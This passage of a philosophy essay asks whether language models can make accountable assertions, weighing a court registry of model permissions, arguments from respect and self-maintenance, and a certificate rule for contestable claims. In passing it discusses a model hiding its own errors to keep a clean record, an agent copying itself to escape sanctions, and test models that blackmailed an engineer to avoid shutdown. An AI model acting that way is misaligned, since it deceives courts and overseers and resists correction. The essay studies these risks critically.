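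The condition that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker is harder to meet. If its owner put the thermometer in a drawer after too many bad readings, the thermometer would be no worse off. Losing permissions is bad for the registered model only if the model has some lasting aim that the permissions serve, such as getting legal research done. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that caring about one's surroundings might be enough, which seems to allow for an aim of this kind. If the model gave up other things to keep its permissions, in varied situations and without being told to, that would be some evidence of such an aim. But whether the model has one depends on what training has produced inside it, and the court can't give the model an interest in its permissions just by setting up a register.

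If the model did care about its permissions, it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose it notices a wrong citation in a list it has already filed, and other people find only one such error in ten. If every recorded error counts equally, the average penalty for reporting this one is ten times the penalty for keeping quiet. To make reporting the better choice, the court would have to penalize a self-reported error less than a tenth as much as one somebody else found. Otherwise the model's stake would be in keeping a clean record, which it could do without being correct.

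It might also escape its record altogether. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials after a sanction, much as the owners of a failed business can start a "phoenix company" to avoid its liabilities. The court can remove this advantage by starting every new registration at the lowest permission level, but it would still have to decide what to do about a thousand copies running at once under the same number. If one copy's mistake reduces every copy's permissions, the arrangement is more like disciplining a firm than a person.

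### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models lack *discursive respect*, an attitude towards listeners that real assertion requires. He builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of conversation as a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect, which is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. If someone asks when the last train leaves, a respectful speaker tries to get the time right for that person's sake.

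Almotahari argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, people who receive discursive respect owe it in return, because otherwise they are taking advantage of the other person's effort. He imagines asking a lost stranger at a station whether they need help, then leaving as they start to explain. Someone who did this would fail to do their part in a conversation they had started. But a user who closes a chatbot's tab halfway through a reply doesn't owe it an explanation or an apology. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot can't have discursive respect for the user, since the user would then owe it respect too. It therefore can't take part in the kind of cooperation through which people pass on knowledge by giving their word.

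He presents this as his version of a remark by the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Almotahari suggests, more tentatively, that models lack a kind of vulnerability. Being ignored can make a person feel small or threaten how she sees herself. He accepts that if models were vulnerable in this way, his argument would support the view that they can cooperate in conversation.

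The registered model doesn't meet this objection. Restricting what it can file doesn't make it feel humiliated, and a clerk who closes its window mid-sentence still owes it nothing. A heavier penalty or a longer memory wouldn't change that.

The argument is weaker as a test of whether a model cares about its listener. A librarian whom no rudeness could upset might still go to great trouble to find readers the right answer. She would respect her readers, and walking out while she was talking would still be rude. So vulnerability to disrespect doesn't seem necessary either for caring about a listener or for deserving respect in return. Almotahari could reply that the librarian is still a person and can be harmed in other ways. But examining what a model does for its listener would be more informative than examining what we owe the model. For example, researchers could check whether it corrects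 a false belief that the user would rather keep. The evidence on sycophancy suggests that many models would do badly on that test, for reasons unrelated to whether they can feel hurt.

Almotahari also uses the argument to question whether models understand truth. Someone who understands winning at chess can recognise a winning position and also knows that players normally aim for one. Similarly, he argues, someone who understands truth knows how to use it to decide what to assert, and in a conversation this means trying to get things right for the listener. If models can't do that, it is unclear how they could understand what it is for a sentence to be true. He offers this as a challenge, not a proof, and says it rests on a debatable theory of concepts.

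When Kumaran and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to lower its confidence, the model declined more questions, so something close to an estimate of truth helps to control what it says. This can happen without the model having any respect for the listener, and a developer who only wants fewer false answers may not need anything more.

### Having to keep oneself going

A person's interest in being correct often starts with her body. The neuroscientists Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio start from this idea in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They ask whose goals an intelligent agent pursues, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A living thing has to keep its internal conditions within a narrow range to survive, a process called *homeostasis*. Man and Damasio argue that an intelligent agent should likewise have self-preservation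 as a "meta-goal" of its own. They propose machines that would follow the principle of homeostasis and have an artificial equivalent of feeling, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *add feelings to ai to achieve general intelligence* (2019).

This fits the mushroom gatherer, because a poisonous mushroom would damage the same body that her judgement is supposed to protect. A wrong answer doesn't damage a language model in this way. Its parameters stay intact, and its computers still get electricity if it gets a birthday wrong. The same is true of the registered model, which can lose every permission it has and still work perfectly.

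The court could go further and make the model pay for its own computing time out of fees for accurate citations, then delete it if the money ran out. The model's survival would then depend on being correct, but the model might not care whether it survived. A business also has to earn enough to survive, and we don't usually think this gives it feelings.

If a model did mind being shut down, flattering paying customers might protect it just as well as being correct. In the fictional dilemmas that Anthropic used to test Claude, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to give a model a stake in its own survival, even if doing so would answer the objection that accountability needs someone who can lose something.

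A system can probably also have something at stake without having to keep itself going. A dying scientist may work hard to correct a mistake in her last paper, although the correction won't prolong her life. Her concern for the truth may well have developed in a creature that had to stay alive, but it no longer helps her survive. Self-maintenance could explain where human stakes come from without being necessary for every stake.

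### Wider ideas of norms and responsibility

These objections all assume that a sanction has to hurt the one who receives it. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a *sanction* as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. They call behaviour *normative* if a widespread and conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative. Neither definition mentions suffering, and they apply their account to machines as well as people.

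On these definitions, people can sanction the registered model, because they can use its public record to express disapproval of invented citations, and the legal profession already has a norm against them. But swearing at a printer would also count as a sanction, though it does nothing to prevent the next jam. To be useful for accountability, a sanction must affect later behaviour, and the court would have to check whether it does.

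The disagreement with Butlin and Viebahn is partly about the meaning of a word and partly about what accountability is for. If its purpose is to stop members of a community from misleading one another, a sanction that reliably changes behaviour may be enough. But people who have been wronged often want more than changed behaviour. They may want the wrongdoer to recognise what happened and regret it, and changing a model's permissions can't produce regret.

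Another reply is that theories of assertion are too closely modelled on people. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever predict that philosophers will be able to find a more general notion of "saying" that fits AI systems, but they don't develop one. Williams and Bayne think such a notion could settle the matter only if someone developed it and showed that it was better than existing theories.

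Williams and Bayne suggest instead that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She may only partly grasp what she is saying, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. But she can learn from an adult who tells her that an animal is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Williams and Bayne call her a *proto-asserter*, someone with some of the abilities assertion involves, and they put advanced chatbots in the same broad category. Chatbots can defend, explain and withdraw a claim, and they appear to have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs. The thermometer has none of these abilities, but Williams and Bayne argue that if engineers added them one by one, it would become less obvious that the thermometer couldn't assert anything.

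The registered model goes further in this direction than an ordinary chatbot, because it can remember what it said last month and correct it. But we don't hold toddlers fully accountable, and when one says something that causes trouble, her parents usually deal with it. Adults correct her partly because they expect her to become someone who cares about being believed. Nobody has shown that correcting a model has a similar result. Being a proto-asserter may therefore make a model's words count as claims without making the model accountable for them.

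Löhr argues that someone has to answer to the particular person who was misled. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, you owe it to her to have a good reason for saying so. He imagines a future home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. It mistakenly gives a user in Amsterdam the starting time of a film in Hong Kong, then apologises and promises to be more careful. The manufacturer didn't choose this statement and couldn't have predicted it, and the product was sold as one that was supposed to make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that the manufacturer doesn't owe the user an answer for the mistake, but the assistant doesn't seem able to owe one either. He calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*.

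Several philosophers try to solve the problem of how to sanction a chatbot by treating it as a proxy for its owner or maker. Williams and Bayne explain that Butlin and Viebahn doubt this works in general. A messenger who reads out a script isn't making the assertion herself. An envoy who is free to choose her words does make assertions about what her employer believes, and she can be sanctioned if she gets them wrong. A chatbot chooses its words more freely than the messenger, but if we treat it as an envoy, we still have to find a way to sanction it.

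Löhr thinks we must therefore either widen our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. He prefers to widen the notion. The dilemma may be less severe than he suggests, because we already say that clocks tell the time, and we don't look for anyone who owes us the truth. Courts also assign responsibility for individual statements that nobody chose. A German court recently held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's claims, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

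*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares AI agents with ships, which can be sued in their own name so that there is always something to sanction. A ship has no interests, but seizing it is effective because its owners want it back. The registered model could work in the same way if its operator lost income whenever the model's permissions shrank. The scheme wouldn't then depend on the model having interests, but the stake would belong to the operator, not the model.

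Under a wider notion of responsibility, the model could still have useful duties towards the person it misled. The court could require it to notify everyone who received a wrong citation, withdraw the claim and explain how the error arose. These duties would meet much of what Löhr wants from a speaker, though the explanation would help only if it described what really happened. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that the people an AI system affects should be able to question it in this way.

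An apology would be a more doubtful addition. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, observe that people apologize to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots routinely produce text that only has the form of an apology. The registered model could repair some trust by making fewer mistakes afterwards, which readers could confirm from its record, but saying "I'm sorry" would add nothing to that evidence.

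### What a listener needs

If an airport announcement gives a passenger the right gate, it makes little difference to her whether a person or a computer made it, or whether the speaker had anything to lose. Almotahari accepts that a sufficiently reliable model can pass on knowledge without respecting anyone, and compares this with the way macaques communicate through reliable signals. His objection is to calling the model's output assertion, so it gives the passenger no reason to ignore an accurate announcement.

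But listeners often want a speaker to have a stake as well. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that when someone publicly asserts something, readers want her to stake some of her reputation on it. One reason is that a stake can be evidence of reliability when they have little other evidence. A patient who has never met his surgeon can't check hundreds of her earlier operations, but he knows she could lose her licence.

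A long public record makes this kind of evidence less important. If the registered model has filed 10,000 citations and 9,990 were correct, a judge can predict the next one better from that record than from knowing that its author feared a fine. But the record is a good guide only to similar work. In an area of law with few published decisions, the model may make far more mistakes than its record suggests. A lawyer who could lose her reputation has a reason to slow down when she notices that a case is unfamiliar. The record can replace her stake in familiar cases, but in unfamiliar ones the model would also need to recognise that it was likely to be less reliable and take more care.

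A stake also matters after something goes wrong. If a false announcement makes a passenger miss her flight, it doesn't help her that 99.9% of announcements are correct. She needs an explanation, a new ticket and perhaps compensation. The airline can provide all of these, so the airline is the one that needs something to lose. Otherwise it has little reason to help her or fix the announcements.

### Making claims contestable

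If the speaker can't suffer a loss, another option is to make its claims easy to challenge. Jülich (*Upholding Epistemic Agency*, 2026) proposes a rule for AI systems in high-stakes domains, where outputs could affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it supplies a *certificate*, a body of evidence that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give a reason.

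The rule comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can construct a proof of it. For example, he would not have accepted that the decimal digits of π either contain a thousand zeros in a row or don't, unless there was a method for finding the zeros or proving that they weren't there. Most people would say that one or the other must be true, even if no one can tell which. Jülich applies the same rule to what an AI system says in public, but replaces mathematical proof with evidence that people can later revise.

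For a legal citation, the certificate might be a link to the official report of the case and the passage that supports the lawyer's point. A denial needs evidence too. A system could deny that a case exists if it is missing from a complete official index, but should answer "Undetermined" if it is missing from a partial database. "Asserted" means the evidence meets the declared standard, not that the claim is certainly true. If a higher court later overturns the decision, a claim that relied on it can change status without any change in the model.

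This differs from telling a model to abstain below a certain confidence. A model that is 99% sure of a citation but can't produce the case has to answer "Undetermined". Jülich lets confidence estimates contribute to a certificate but not replace one. He argues that confident verdicts can damage democratic debate even when they are well calibrated, because they encourage citizens to accept conclusions without examining the reasons.

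He also shows why the third answer is necessary. A system that must answer yes or no to every question in its field, with a valid certificate for each answer, must be able to settle every question in that field. No system can do this in an area such as law or medicine, so one that always gives a verdict must sometimes do so without adequate evidence. A developer can't fix this by adjusting a confidence threshold.

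The objections about interests, respect and self-maintenance don't apply to the rule, because it doesn't require the system to have any of them. The rule also protects the reader earlier than the registered model's penalties do, since a missing certificate is visible before anyone relies on the claim. The penalties take effect after somebody has found a mistake. The two could work together, with the court reducing the model's permissions whenever a certificate turned out to be faulty.

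If GPT-4o had followed this rule when Hancock was drafting his declaration, it could not have produced records for the invented articles. It is harder to catch a real article that doesn't support the claim attached to it. The link would look sound until somebody read the article, and a model trained on people's approval might become good at choosing sources that look convincing. Contestable claims therefore still need people with the time and motivation to contest them. The plaintiffs in Minnesota were motivated because they wanted to win their lawsuit.
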